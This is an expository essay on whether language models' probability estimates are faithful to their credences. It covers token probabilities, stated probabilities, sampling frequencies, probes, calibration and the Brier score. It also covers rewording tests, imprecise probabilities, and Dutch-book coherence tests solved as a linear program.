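# Faithful probability estimates from language models: what they are and whether current models give them

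## What kinds of probability can be read from a language model?

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. People now ask these models questions that call for a probability, such as whether a ceasefire will hold or a mole is malignant, and the models nearly always give a number. It is hard to tell whether that number reflects anything else about the model, partly because a language model yields several different quantities that are all called probabilities.

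### From the next token to an answer

The last layer of the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into token probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. To generate text, the program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given everything before it. If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of an answer, "will" 0.8 after "It", and "rain" 0.3 after "It will", the answer begins "It will rain" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12.

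That 0.12 is the probability of a particular wording. "Rain is likely" and "Yes" would express much the same forecast, and each takes its own share of the probability. People also don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper about mistaking the probability of text for the probability that a claim is true, cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas leave out the colour. A perfect model of human text would have the same bias. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, an AI safety non-profit that wants to build a different kind of predictor, also distinguishes a token probability, which measures how likely a continuation is, from the truth of the claim.

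So far this describes pretraining, in which developers fit the model to a large body of text. They then post-train the resulting "base" model, usually by training it further on examples of good responses to instructions and then applying reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. Each response is rewarded individually. As Wagner and Abend point out, the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best response, and only an added penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model keeps training from producing that result.

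If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that imitates honest reports of its tosses should give "heads" a token probability of 0.6. A model rewarded for guessing the next toss should give "heads" a token probability of 1, because always guessing heads succeeds 60% of the time, while guessing heads at random on 60% of tosses succeeds only 52% of the time. A model asked for the chance of heads should write "60%". All three outputs are correct, but only the first model's token probability for "heads" equals the chance of heads.

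Real models behave much like the guesser. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten times each to flip a coin. Every reply was heads, and both models gave it a token probability above 0.99, even when the prompt specified a fair coin. Yet in conversation both models could give the correct odds for such scenarios. These models are useless as a substitute for a coin, but it would be a mistake to infer that they put the chance of heads near 1.

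Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the answer then depends on that text. If the chain ends "so rain is unlikely", nearly all the probability goes to "No", however evenly the model split it beforehand. Token probabilities read before and after the reasoning can therefore differ a lot, and anyone who uses them has to decide which to read. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to forecast news events, by comparing its normal answers with answers it gave after an empty reasoning block. Reasoning concentrated the token probability on the leading candidate for about two-thirds of the questions. It barely changed the confidence the model wrote down (the rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.90), and it improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage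 points. This is one specialised model, and others may well gain more from reasoning.

### Four readings of one forecast

LawZero uses the claim that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 as an example. There are four common ways to get a probability for this claim from a model. The values below are invented to show the arithmetic.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) prompts the model to act as an expert forecaster, to give "a probability estimate between 0 and 1 UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES", and to use the base rate if it cannot answer. If the model writes 0.20, that is its stated probability. The model also assigns probabilities to the digit tokens it could write, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes using these. For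 example, if the model had a 70% chance of writing 0.20 and a 30% chance of writing 0.30, the weighted average would be 0.23.

Another way is to show the model the claim, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probabilities of those two tokens at the point where the answer would start. For example, "True" might get 0.06 and "False" 0.54, with the other 0.40 spread over openings such as "I" or "It". Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, discard the remainder and normalise, which here gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.10. The method goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), where Anthropic researchers used it to have a model judge its own proposed answers and named the result P(True). Offering two fixed options removes most of the competition between phrasings, but it doesn't reduce the model's tendency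 to back the likelier option outright, so the coin problem remains.

Sampling frequency is the share of repeated samples in which a model gives a particular answer. If a model is asked "Will it rain in Montreal that day?" in 16 separate conversations and says yes once, the estimate is 1/16, or about 0.06. Open questions also require a rule for which answers count as the same. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) have a second model reduce each reply to a short form, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" fall into one class. Sixteen samples give a coarse estimate. If the long-run frequency were 0.20, the standard error would be 0.10. The result also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token distribution before each draw. Matta and colleagues sample at 0.5, and at that setting a one-token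 answer with a 20% chance of "Yes" comes out as "Yes" only about 6% of the time. The method suits yes-or-no forecasts badly, because a model that always picks the more likely answer will say no all 16 times for an event with a 40% chance.

The last reading goes inside the model. As it processes text, a model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations, using questions whose answers they already have, while the model itself stays fixed. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual linear form:

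p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are the weights and constant learned in training. The training labels determine what p means. The probes of Sarfati and colleagues predict whether the model's forecast will turn out correct. The probes in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) instead predict whether the model's sampled answers will disagree with one another. Suppose the model forecasts "no rain" and a correctness probe computes w·h + b = 1.1. Then p is 0.75, so the implied probability of rain is 0.25.

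| Reading | Value here | Access it needs | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.20 | Any chat interface | One reply |
| "True" against "False" | 0.10 | Token probabilities for both words | One token |
| Sampling frequency | 0.06 | Any chat interface | 16 replies, each with its own reasoning |
| Probe | 0.25 | The model's activations, plus questions with known answers | Almost nothing, once someone has trained the probe |

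The training behind that last row is modest. For two open models Sarfati and colleagues used 11,835 reasoning traces from 3,945 forecasting questions.

Access is the tighter constraint, and it has shrunk for commercial models. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves the corresponding field empty. The interface also returns only one answer per call, so 16 samples take 16 calls, and recent Claude models reject any temperature below 1. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked about the missing probabilities in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* and was told that 3.X models no longer return them. OpenAI's support varies by model. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's forum, developers quote an error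 message refusing token probabilities for reasoning models. Some models did return them with reasoning switched off, but several failed when a request asked for two or more alternatives, which is the minimum needed to compare "True" with "False". Models with downloadable weights have none of these limits, which is why so much of the research uses them.

The four values in the table were invented to disagree. Real ones often disagree as well, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies comparing stated probabilities with token probabilities reach different conclusions about which is better. Any of the four is faithful only if the model has an underlying degree of belief that the number matches, so the method used to obtain a number is not enough to make it faithful.

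### The rules that probabilities obey

Probabilities for related claims constrain one another. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.25 that a day in Montreal will be mild (above freezing), 0.5 that it will rain if it is mild, and 0.1 that it will rain if it is not, then the forecaster's overall probability of rain must be 0.2 to be consistent.

The product rule gives the probability of two things together: P(mild and rain) = P(mild) × P(rain, given mild) = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A conjunction is never more likely than either of its parts. The rule of total probability gives P(rain) by adding the probabilities of rain when it is mild and rain when it is not: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.20. The probabilities of rain and no rain sum to one, so P(no rain) = 0.80.

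Bayes' rule runs the reasoning backwards. If all the forecaster hears is that it rained, the probability that the day was mild becomes

P(mild, given rain) = P(mild and rain) / P(rain) = 0.125 / 0.20 = 0.625

A set of numbers that fits one probability distribution in this way is coherent. Someone who puts 0.20 on rain and 0.30 on a mild day with rain has made a mistake, and we can tell without knowing what the weather turns out to be. But a forecaster who puts 0.9 on rain for every January day in Montreal can be coherent and still be badly wrong.

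Bayes' rule is simpler in odds or log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of a mild day start at 1 to 3. Rain is five times as likely on a mild day as on a cold one (0.5 against 0.1), so learning that it rained multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 3, which is a probability of 0.625, as before. In log-odds the multiplication becomes an addition, −1.10 + 1.61 = 0.51. Log-odds also spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 is a step of 0.04, while going from 0.01 to 0.02 is a step of 0.70, which seems right for a change that doubles a risk. The sum inside a linear probe, w·h + b, is a log-odds.

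### Calibration and the Brier score

Once outcomes are known, researchers can also test forecasts against them. A forecaster is calibrated if, among claims given probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bins by probability, find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of claims that came true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it.

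Post-training tends to make this error worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice exam questions, using the token probabilities of the answer letters. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.1% while calibration error rose from 0.066 to 0.167. Across the six models, calibration error grew by about 16 percentage points on average, mostly because of the training itself and partly because of the chat format. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that base models' sampling frequencies were well calibrated on question answering when the models gave short direct answers, and that both post-training and chain-of-thought reasoning broke this calibration.

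A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Suppose that of 200 January days, 50 are mild and 150 are cold, and it rains on 25 of the mild days and 15 of the cold ones. One forecaster gives a 0.20 chance of rain every day, while another gives 0.5 on mild days and 0.1 on cold days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella. Matta and colleagues make the same criticism of using calibration to evaluate language models, because a model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would count as well calibrated.

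The Brier score separates the two forecasters. It is the mean of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and lower is better. The constant forecaster scores 0.16 and the discriminating one 0.13. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the chance of rain is 0.20, a forecast of 0.20 scores 0.16 on average, a forecast of 0.10 scores 0.17 and a forecast of 0 scores 0.20.

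### What people do with the number

Forecasters use the probability in further calculations. To estimate the chance of a closure next winter, a port authority has to multiply the chance of a severe storm by the chance of closure given such a storm, and it will probably get the two figures from separate questions. If the figures are inconsistent with each other, their product is meaningless, even if each looks reasonable alone.

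Medical triage depends on small probabilities. "Unlikely to be a heart attack" could describe a risk of 2% or 0.2%, but among 1,000 patients sent home with chest pain, 2% means 20 missed heart attacks and 0.2% means two. When a blood test comes back, the estimate also has to change by the amount Bayes' rule gives.

The kind of probability used can also determine whether a question is handed to a person. Ghosh and colleagues give a model one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Answering has expected value p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. The threshold would be higher in a clinic. If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as having a doctor review the case, the model should answer alone only when its probability of being right is above 0.98. Suppose the model writes 0.99, but 15 of its 16 sampled answers agree, which gives 0.94.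 The hospital's software would send the case to a doctor if it used the sampled agreement, but not if it used the written probability.

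## When is a stated probability faithful?

A probability obtained from a language model is faithful if it accurately reports the model's credence in the claim. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model may not have one. When a model writes 0.20 for rain in Montreal, the report is faithful if the model's credence in rain is 0.20. This doesn't depend on whether it rains or on what the model writes about other claims.

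Faithfulness is a property of a single answer, such as one forecast of 0.20. Coherence is a property of a set of answers to related questions, and calibration is a property of a long run of answers and their outcomes, so it makes no sense to call a single forecast calibrated. People often confuse faithfulness with the other two, probably because a good human forecaster tries to achieve all three at once.

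### Three demands that come apart

Suppose a model's credence in rain is 0.9 for every January day in Montreal, its credence in a dry day is 0.1, and it writes exactly those numbers, but it rains on only a fifth of the days. The reports are faithful and coherent but very badly calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes". Removing them requires better knowledge, because the model already reports its uncertainty correctly.

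Suppose the model's credences are 0.20 for rain and 0.30 for a mild day with rain, and it writes both. The reports are faithful because they match its credences, but incoherent because a mild day with rain can't be more likely than rain. If a program then lowered the 0.30 to 0.15, the reports would be coherent, but the 0.15 would be unfaithful because the model's credence is still 0.30.

A model can also be coherent and calibrated without being faithful. If its own credence in rain is 0.6 but it copies the weather service's 0.20 for rain and 0.80 for no rain, its stated probabilities are coherent, and calibrated if the service's forecasts are, but they don't reflect the model's own credence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) quotes a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated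 individual".

Calibration without coherence is possible too, and Matta and colleagues show it with a model that attaches the same confidence to everything. Say the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and gives every answer a probability of 0.6. Their measure of miscalibration differs from expected calibration error only in squaring the gaps before averaging them and then taking the square root. All 1,000 answers land in one bin, so the error is

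√[(1000/1000) × (0.6 − 0.6)²] = 0

No forecaster can beat that score. But if someone asks the model how likely it is that the capital of France is Paris, and then that it is Lyon, it gives 0.6 both times, for a total of 1.2. The calibration score doesn't reflect this inconsistency because it covers only the one answer the model gave to each question.

The zero error also depends on the mix of questions. If half are about capital cities, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about football results, where it is right 30% of the time, then 0.6 is 0.3 too low for the capitals and 0.3 too high for the football results. Matta and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme case, the subset of questions that the model got wrong, where the error is 0.6. I think that case proves less than it seems to, because even a perfect forecaster of fair coins would look miscalibrated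 on the tosses that came up tails. Splitting the questions by topic is fairer because a tester can do it before knowing which answers are right.

### A credence and an estimate of it

To say what a faithful report has to match, Matta and colleagues start from an ideal believer. They imagine a space of world-states, each a complete way that things could be, and a single probability distribution P over all of them. Every question has one right answer in each world. The credence in an answer is then the total probability of the worlds where that answer is right:

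c(x, y) = P(worlds in which y is the right answer to x)

For a January day in Montreal, four worlds are enough: mild and wet (0.125), mild and dry (0.125), cold and wet (0.075), and cold and dry (0.675). The credence in rain is 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.20, the credence in a mild day is 0.25, and the credence in a mild day with rain is 0.125. Credences built this way can't break the rules of probability, because they are sums of the same four weights. The wording of the question also makes no difference, because "Will it rain?" and "Will the day be wet?" are about the same worlds.

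Nobody can read c off a model's weights. What researchers have is an estimator, written ĉ, which is any procedure that takes the text of a question and an answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. Stated probabilities, "True" against "False" comparisons and sampling frequencies are all estimators, and each of them needs an assumption to get from ĉ to c. A stated probability matches the credence only if the model can introspect accurately and turn the result into a suitable number. Sampling needs what Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness. If g(x, y) is the chance that a randomly sampled reply to x means y, the assumption is that

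g(x, y) = c(x, y) for every question x and answer y

They point out that studies based on sampling usually rely on this implicitly. The equation links the variation in g, which comes from drawing tokens at random, to the spread in c, which comes from not knowing which world is the actual one.

There are good reasons to doubt that g and c are equal. Matta and colleagues observe that a rational agent who scores only for right answers will give the answer in which it has the highest credence. It would give that answer every time, so g would be 1 even if c were 0.6. The same thing happens when models asked to flip a coin always say heads. Changing the temperature also changes g but leaves the model's weights, and so presumably its credences, the same. So g can generally equal c at one temperature at most, and there is no particular reason to think it is the 0.5 that Matta and colleagues used.

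Yona and colleagues make much the same assumption when they define faithfulness. They call a model's uncertainty faithful when the hedging in each answer matches the model's intrinsic uncertainty. In terms of behaviour, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. One advantage of this definition is that a model can satisfy it even if it can't distinguish its true answers from its false ones. The definition seems reasonable for the questions they study, which are about obscure facts, since a model that is guessing at a date will probably guess differently the next time. It suits forecasts badly, because a model with a credence of 0.4 in rain may answer "no" every time, and by this definition it should then express confidence that the day will be dry.

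### What an incoherent answer refutes

If a model writes 0.20 for rain and 0.30 for a mild day with rain, no probability distribution fits both numbers. As Matta and colleagues argue, such a violation shows that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the written numbers don't reflect them faithfully, or both, but the violation alone doesn't show which.

Matta and colleagues use rewording tests to tell whether incoherent probabilities come from the estimator or from the model's beliefs. The tester rewords the question or the answer without changing its meaning, then compares the numbers. Since credences attach to meanings, a faithful estimator should return the same number both times. If the numbers differ, the estimator is at fault. If they stay the same and the incoherence remains, Matta and colleagues attribute it to the model's beliefs.

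An estimator can pass every rewording test and still misreport a model's credences. For example, if a model has coherent credences of 0.20 for rain and 0.80 for no rain, an estimator that always returns the square root of the credence will return 0.45 and 0.89, which add up to 1.34. It passes the tests because it returns the same two values for every wording, but both values are wrong. Any distortion that depends only on the size of the credence will also pass, and so will an estimator that returns nearly 1 for everything.

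Failing a rewording test doesn't prove that a stated probability is unfaithful either. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether models can do Bayesian inference, treats sensitivity to wording as a kind of incoherence. It looks for Dutch books, and one of its tests is whether a model's probabilities attach to events or only to their descriptions. If a model gives 0.20 to "rain" and 0.30 to "a wet day", a bettor can buy a bet from it at 0.20, sell the same bet back at 0.30 and keep 0.10 whatever the weather. But the model may be faithfully reporting credences that differ with the wording, just as someone who doesn't know that Everest and Chomolungma are the same mountain can sincerely have different credences about the two. Matta and colleagues rule this out by definition, because their credence function has only one value for all wordings with the same meaning.

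So the rewording tests only partly separate the two hypotheses. In the original experiments, the sampling estimator that Matta and colleagues used broke the coherence rules and also gave different estimates when the wording changed. By their own criterion, they therefore can't attribute the violations to the model's beliefs, although they describe the violations as failures of the model. Their fallback is that, whichever hypothesis is false, nobody should use the numbers in a calculation that requires coherent probabilities.

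### Is there a credence to report?

The formal account defines a credence but leaves open whether language models have credences. Keeling and Street defend three claims about this question.

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers who call a model 75% confident generally mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence about all sorts of facts, not only about which token comes next, so their remarks are hard to read as shorthand for token probabilities. The stated aims of the research also often include making models honest about their own internal states. Keeling and Street think this fits badly with reading the remarks as descriptions of useful numbers that engineers have extracted, with no belief behind them. A worry that the model is only imitating a calibrated person makes little sense unless there is something else that it ought to be reporting.

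Their metaphysical claim is that models may plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. By a credence they mean a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour, as opposed to a mathematical summary of an agent's choices. They set aside what models write about their own beliefs, because a system trained to mimic human language would produce such reports whether or not it had credences. A more promising argument is that credences would explain what models can do, such as finding their way around a space described in text, but statistical patterns in language might explain that too. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, so the activations contain some information about truth. That information might not play the role of a belief, though, and it might not come in degrees.

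Keeling and Street argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods of measuring them may fail to track them. This epistemic claim is the most damaging one for anyone who wants to measure credences. They object that a model draws each stated probability at random from several it could have written, so the number matches the credence only by luck. This seems their weakest objection, because a noisy measurement is still informative, and averaging many replies removes most of the noise, as they more or less accept.

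Another problem with sampling frequencies is that they depend on the user's settings, such as temperature and top-p. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a model that assigns 0.92 to "No" and 0.08 to "Yes" will never answer "Yes". Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 with no such cut-off is the natural choice, because it reproduces the distribution the model learned. They still find no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies follow the model's credences.

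For token probabilities, they look for a "bridge principle" that would turn probabilities of words into a credence in a claim. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and its first word has these invented probabilities: "Yes" 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.15, and 0.10 for irrelevant words. Taking "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.50 but ignores "Sure", which means the same thing. Adding the two gives 0.60, but the same method gives 0.15 for the claim that he didn't direct it, so the two credences don't add up to one. Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 gives 0.80, which is how the "True" against "False" reading works. But this ignores "Probably", which also expresses a legitimate attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine its probability with that of "Yes" or "Sure". All of these values may also change if the question begins "Is it true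 that". Telling the model to answer only "True" or "False" would reduce the probability of other words, but it wouldn't show how to turn word probabilities into a credence.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out the conditions an internal state must meet to count as a belief. An experimenter can get honest credences from people by paying them more for a better Brier score. A model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether money would motivate it if it could. But researchers can inspect and edit everything inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs there.

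They set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate about matters the model has had every chance to learn. It should be coherent, which for them includes giving the same result when the wording changes. It should be uniform, so that one method of reading it works for geography as well as arithmetic. And the model should use it to work out what to write, which researchers can test by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the answers get worse.

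None of these is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a method for training probes to tell true statements from false ones and found that the original datasets contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth. Another reason coherence is too weak is that properties such as "true and easy to verify" can obey the same formal rules as truth. Uniformity may be out of reach for present methods. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false differs between positive and negative statements about cities.

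If they are right, the three demands are less independent than the earlier cases suggest. A state must be fairly accurate and coherent to be worth calling a belief. A model whose numbers were wildly wrong and contradictory on every subject would have no credences, so nothing it wrote could be faithful. A forecaster can be faithful but incoherent only if the incoherence is limited.

The best recent evidence that models have stable beliefs comes from their behaviour, although Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) were sceptical that behaviour alone could reveal such beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 different prompts about each of 1,500 cases. The cases involved screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for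 a probability, and most asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then used some of the answers to fit one hidden number per case and checked how well it predicted the rest. For highly capable models, this number ranked the cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

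This is roughly what one would expect if capable models have something like credences and can report them, but it doesn't show that the reported numbers match those credences. Smolin and Wilder set the scale of the credence by assuming that the stated probability equals it on average, so a model that always wrote the square root of its credence might fit about as well. They establish only that stated probabilities put cases in much the same order as the model's other behaviour does. Checking the scale requires decisions with known penalties for errors. In such decisions, the strongest model they examined came close to the thresholds in its instructions, and weaker models did not.

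Other work is less encouraging. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only weak agreement between written confidence and internal confidence signals across 30 models and 10 tasks. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) acknowledges that a model's "true" internal probability may fit its decisions better than the number it writes. Neither result contradicts Smolin and Wilder outright, because an internal confidence signal only estimates the model's internal probability.

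### Coherence without belief

Even someone who thinks all talk of machine belief is confused can require a model's probabilities to be coherent. Matta and colleagues check whether any single distribution could have produced a model's answers, without assuming that the model has ideal credences. If none could, the answers can't be read consistently as probabilities, whatever produced them. This holds even if the model answered in separate conversations. Similarly, if a person is asked on Monday about rain and on Tuesday about rain with cold, and both questions concern the same day, the second probability still shouldn't be higher than the first.

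*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) treats a model's stock market forecasts as betting prices and computes how much a bettor could be sure of winning. The result doesn't depend on whether the model believes anything.

I think this reply succeeds for many uses. A port authority that multiplies two probabilities needs them to be coherent and calibrated, but it can ignore how the model produced them. An auditor, however, may want to know whether a model is hiding what it expects, or whether new training has changed its forecasts or only how it words them. Coherent answers don't settle these questions about faithfulness, because a simple program could make any set of answers coherent without changing the model's credences, if it has any.

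### When one number is too few

There are two reasons to think that a model's credence might not be the single number assumed so far. The first comes from an experiment in which Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model had written. A model's weights may fix only a range of possible credences, and the credence then settles somewhere within that range in each conversation.

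The other reason is that a single probability can hide how much evidence is behind it. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that are each split equally between England and Wales as the answer to a question. One may have good grounds for treating the two as equally likely, while the other has no basis for judging. Imprecise probability, an older framework that the paper applies to language models, replaces the single number with a lower and an upper probability. The first model might report 0.45 to 0.55 for each answer, and the second 0.1 to 0.9. If a model's credence is a range, a single number can't fully express it.

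Yang and colleagues ask the model for the smallest probability it considers plausible for each answer and the largest it considers defensible. The smallest probabilities must add up to no more than one. The width of the range measures the model's uncertainty about its own probability. To measure this uncertainty across several answers, they subtract the sum of the smallest probabilities from one. This gives 1 − (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.1 for the informed model and 1 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8 for the ignorant one.

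Yang and colleagues tested this on puzzles in which OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had to infer a rule for transforming strings of letters. Random changes from capitals to lower case made several outputs acceptable, and no number of examples could remove that ambiguity. As the model saw more examples, its errors fell and its ranges narrowed, while the uncertainty implied by an ordinary stated confidence stayed high. When the researchers kept the number of examples fixed and added more random changes, the ranges stayed almost the same. The model's answers seem to separate uncertainty about the rule from uncertainty caused by the random changes.

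Asking for a range helps less on ordinary questions. One test measured how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones on difficult exam questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-5, ranges scored 0.862 and a plain stated confidence scored 0.859, which is no real difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were 0.786 and 0.733. These scores measure usefulness, not faithfulness. Yang and colleagues assume that the values a model writes are approximately rational, but acknowledge that they can't fully verify this. A range also contains two numbers whose faithfulness is in doubt instead of one.

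A person who sees only a single probability can't tell how much ignorance is behind it. A defender of single probabilities could correctly reply that ignorance shows up in how far the number moves when new evidence arrives. Three heads in a row barely change the 0.5 that we give to an ordinary coin, but one injury report might move a football forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. Before that evidence arrives, however, both probabilities are 0.5. The missing information could matter in the hospital that lets a model answer alone only above 0.98. If the model's credence runs from 0.95 to 0.995 and it has to give one number, it might write 0.985, and no doctor would see the case. The full range would show that the case could be on either side of the threshold.

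## How can probabilities be tested without knowing what happened?

Coherence is easier to test than accuracy or agreement with a model's credence, because the test needs only the probabilities the model states and the logical relations between the claims. It therefore works as well for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 as for rain tomorrow. Nobody can score the accuracy of the 2030 forecast until that day, and it is unclear how to compare a stated probability with a credence that may not exist. The usual coherence test treats the probabilities as betting prices and searches for a set of bets that can't lose.

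### Betting prices and sure losses

A Dutch book is a set of trades that loses a person money whatever happens. The trades are in tickets that pay $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. For the philosopher Alan Hájek, a credence of ½ in heads corresponds to valuing a ticket on heads at 50 cents. The Dutch book argument also assumes that the person is willing to buy or sell at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the simplest case. Someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person loses two cents.

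A similar trade works against the model that assigns 0.20 to rain and 0.30 to a mild day with rain. The bettor buys the rain ticket for 20 cents and sells the other for 30 cents, gaining 10 cents. The payouts never reduce that gain, and they add a dollar if the day is cold and wet.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proved in 1937 that a finite set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it. If a single distribution produced all the prices, each price equals the average payout of its ticket under that distribution. Any set of trades then has an average profit of zero, so its profit can't be positive in every outcome. De Finetti also proved the converse, that whenever no distribution fits the prices, some set of trades makes a profit in every outcome.

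*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) argues that the second half of the theorem makes it useful for evaluating models. A test of one rule, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one, can miss violations of other rules. But if a search over all possible sets of bets finds no Dutch book, the same answers will pass every other coherence test.

### The linear program

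Andrews's later paper with Suproteem Sarkar, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, runs this search as a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and limits are weighted sums.

The test starts with a set of events. The model is given 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and forecasts z, the next day's return divided by the standard deviation of those 60 returns. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible values of z into four ranges. An event is z falling in a particular range, or in any of two or three particular ranges. This gives 14 events, and the tester asks for the probability of each in a separate conversation.

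The second ingredient is a list of possible outcomes, divided only as finely as needed to determine which events happen. Here the outcomes are the four ranges. For each event i and outcome j, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't.

The bettor then picks a stake bᵢ for each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. At the model's price pᵢ, the bet earns bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in outcome j. Adding up all the bets gives the total profit in that outcome. Since the bettor doesn't know which outcome will happen, only the worst one counts as guaranteed, and the program finds the stakes that make the worst one as good as possible:

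arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor with any sure profit could increase it indefinitely by raising the stakes. The largest sure profit is never negative, because the bettor can stake nothing, and by de Finetti's theorem it is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The two parts add up to only 0.7833. The best strategy is to buy a third of a ticket on each part, which costs 0.2611, and sell a third of a ticket on the whole, which brings in 0.2722. If the return lands in either part, the bettor receives a third and pays out a third. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays out. The bettor therefore keeps 0.01113 per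 unit staked in all four outcomes, without betting on the other 11 events.

That figure is also the distance to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any one probability. The whole exceeds the sum of its two parts by 0.0334. Raising both parts by 0.01113 and lowering the whole by 0.01113 closes the gap. Three smaller changes couldn't add up to 0.0334.

The two numbers are equal for any set of events. Suppose the nearest coherent set of probabilities is at distance d. If outcomes followed the distribution behind those probabilities, each ticket's average payout would be within d of its price, so a bettor with a total stake of 1 would make at most d on average. The profit in the worst outcome can't exceed the average, so the guaranteed profit is at most d.

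The bettor can always reach d. If an opponent had to announce a distribution over the outcomes before the bettor moved, the bettor would put the whole stake on the event whose price was furthest from its announced probability. The opponent would therefore announce the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is d. The bettor can guarantee just as much when moving first, by the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives the same short proof and credits the result to work from the early 2000s onwards.

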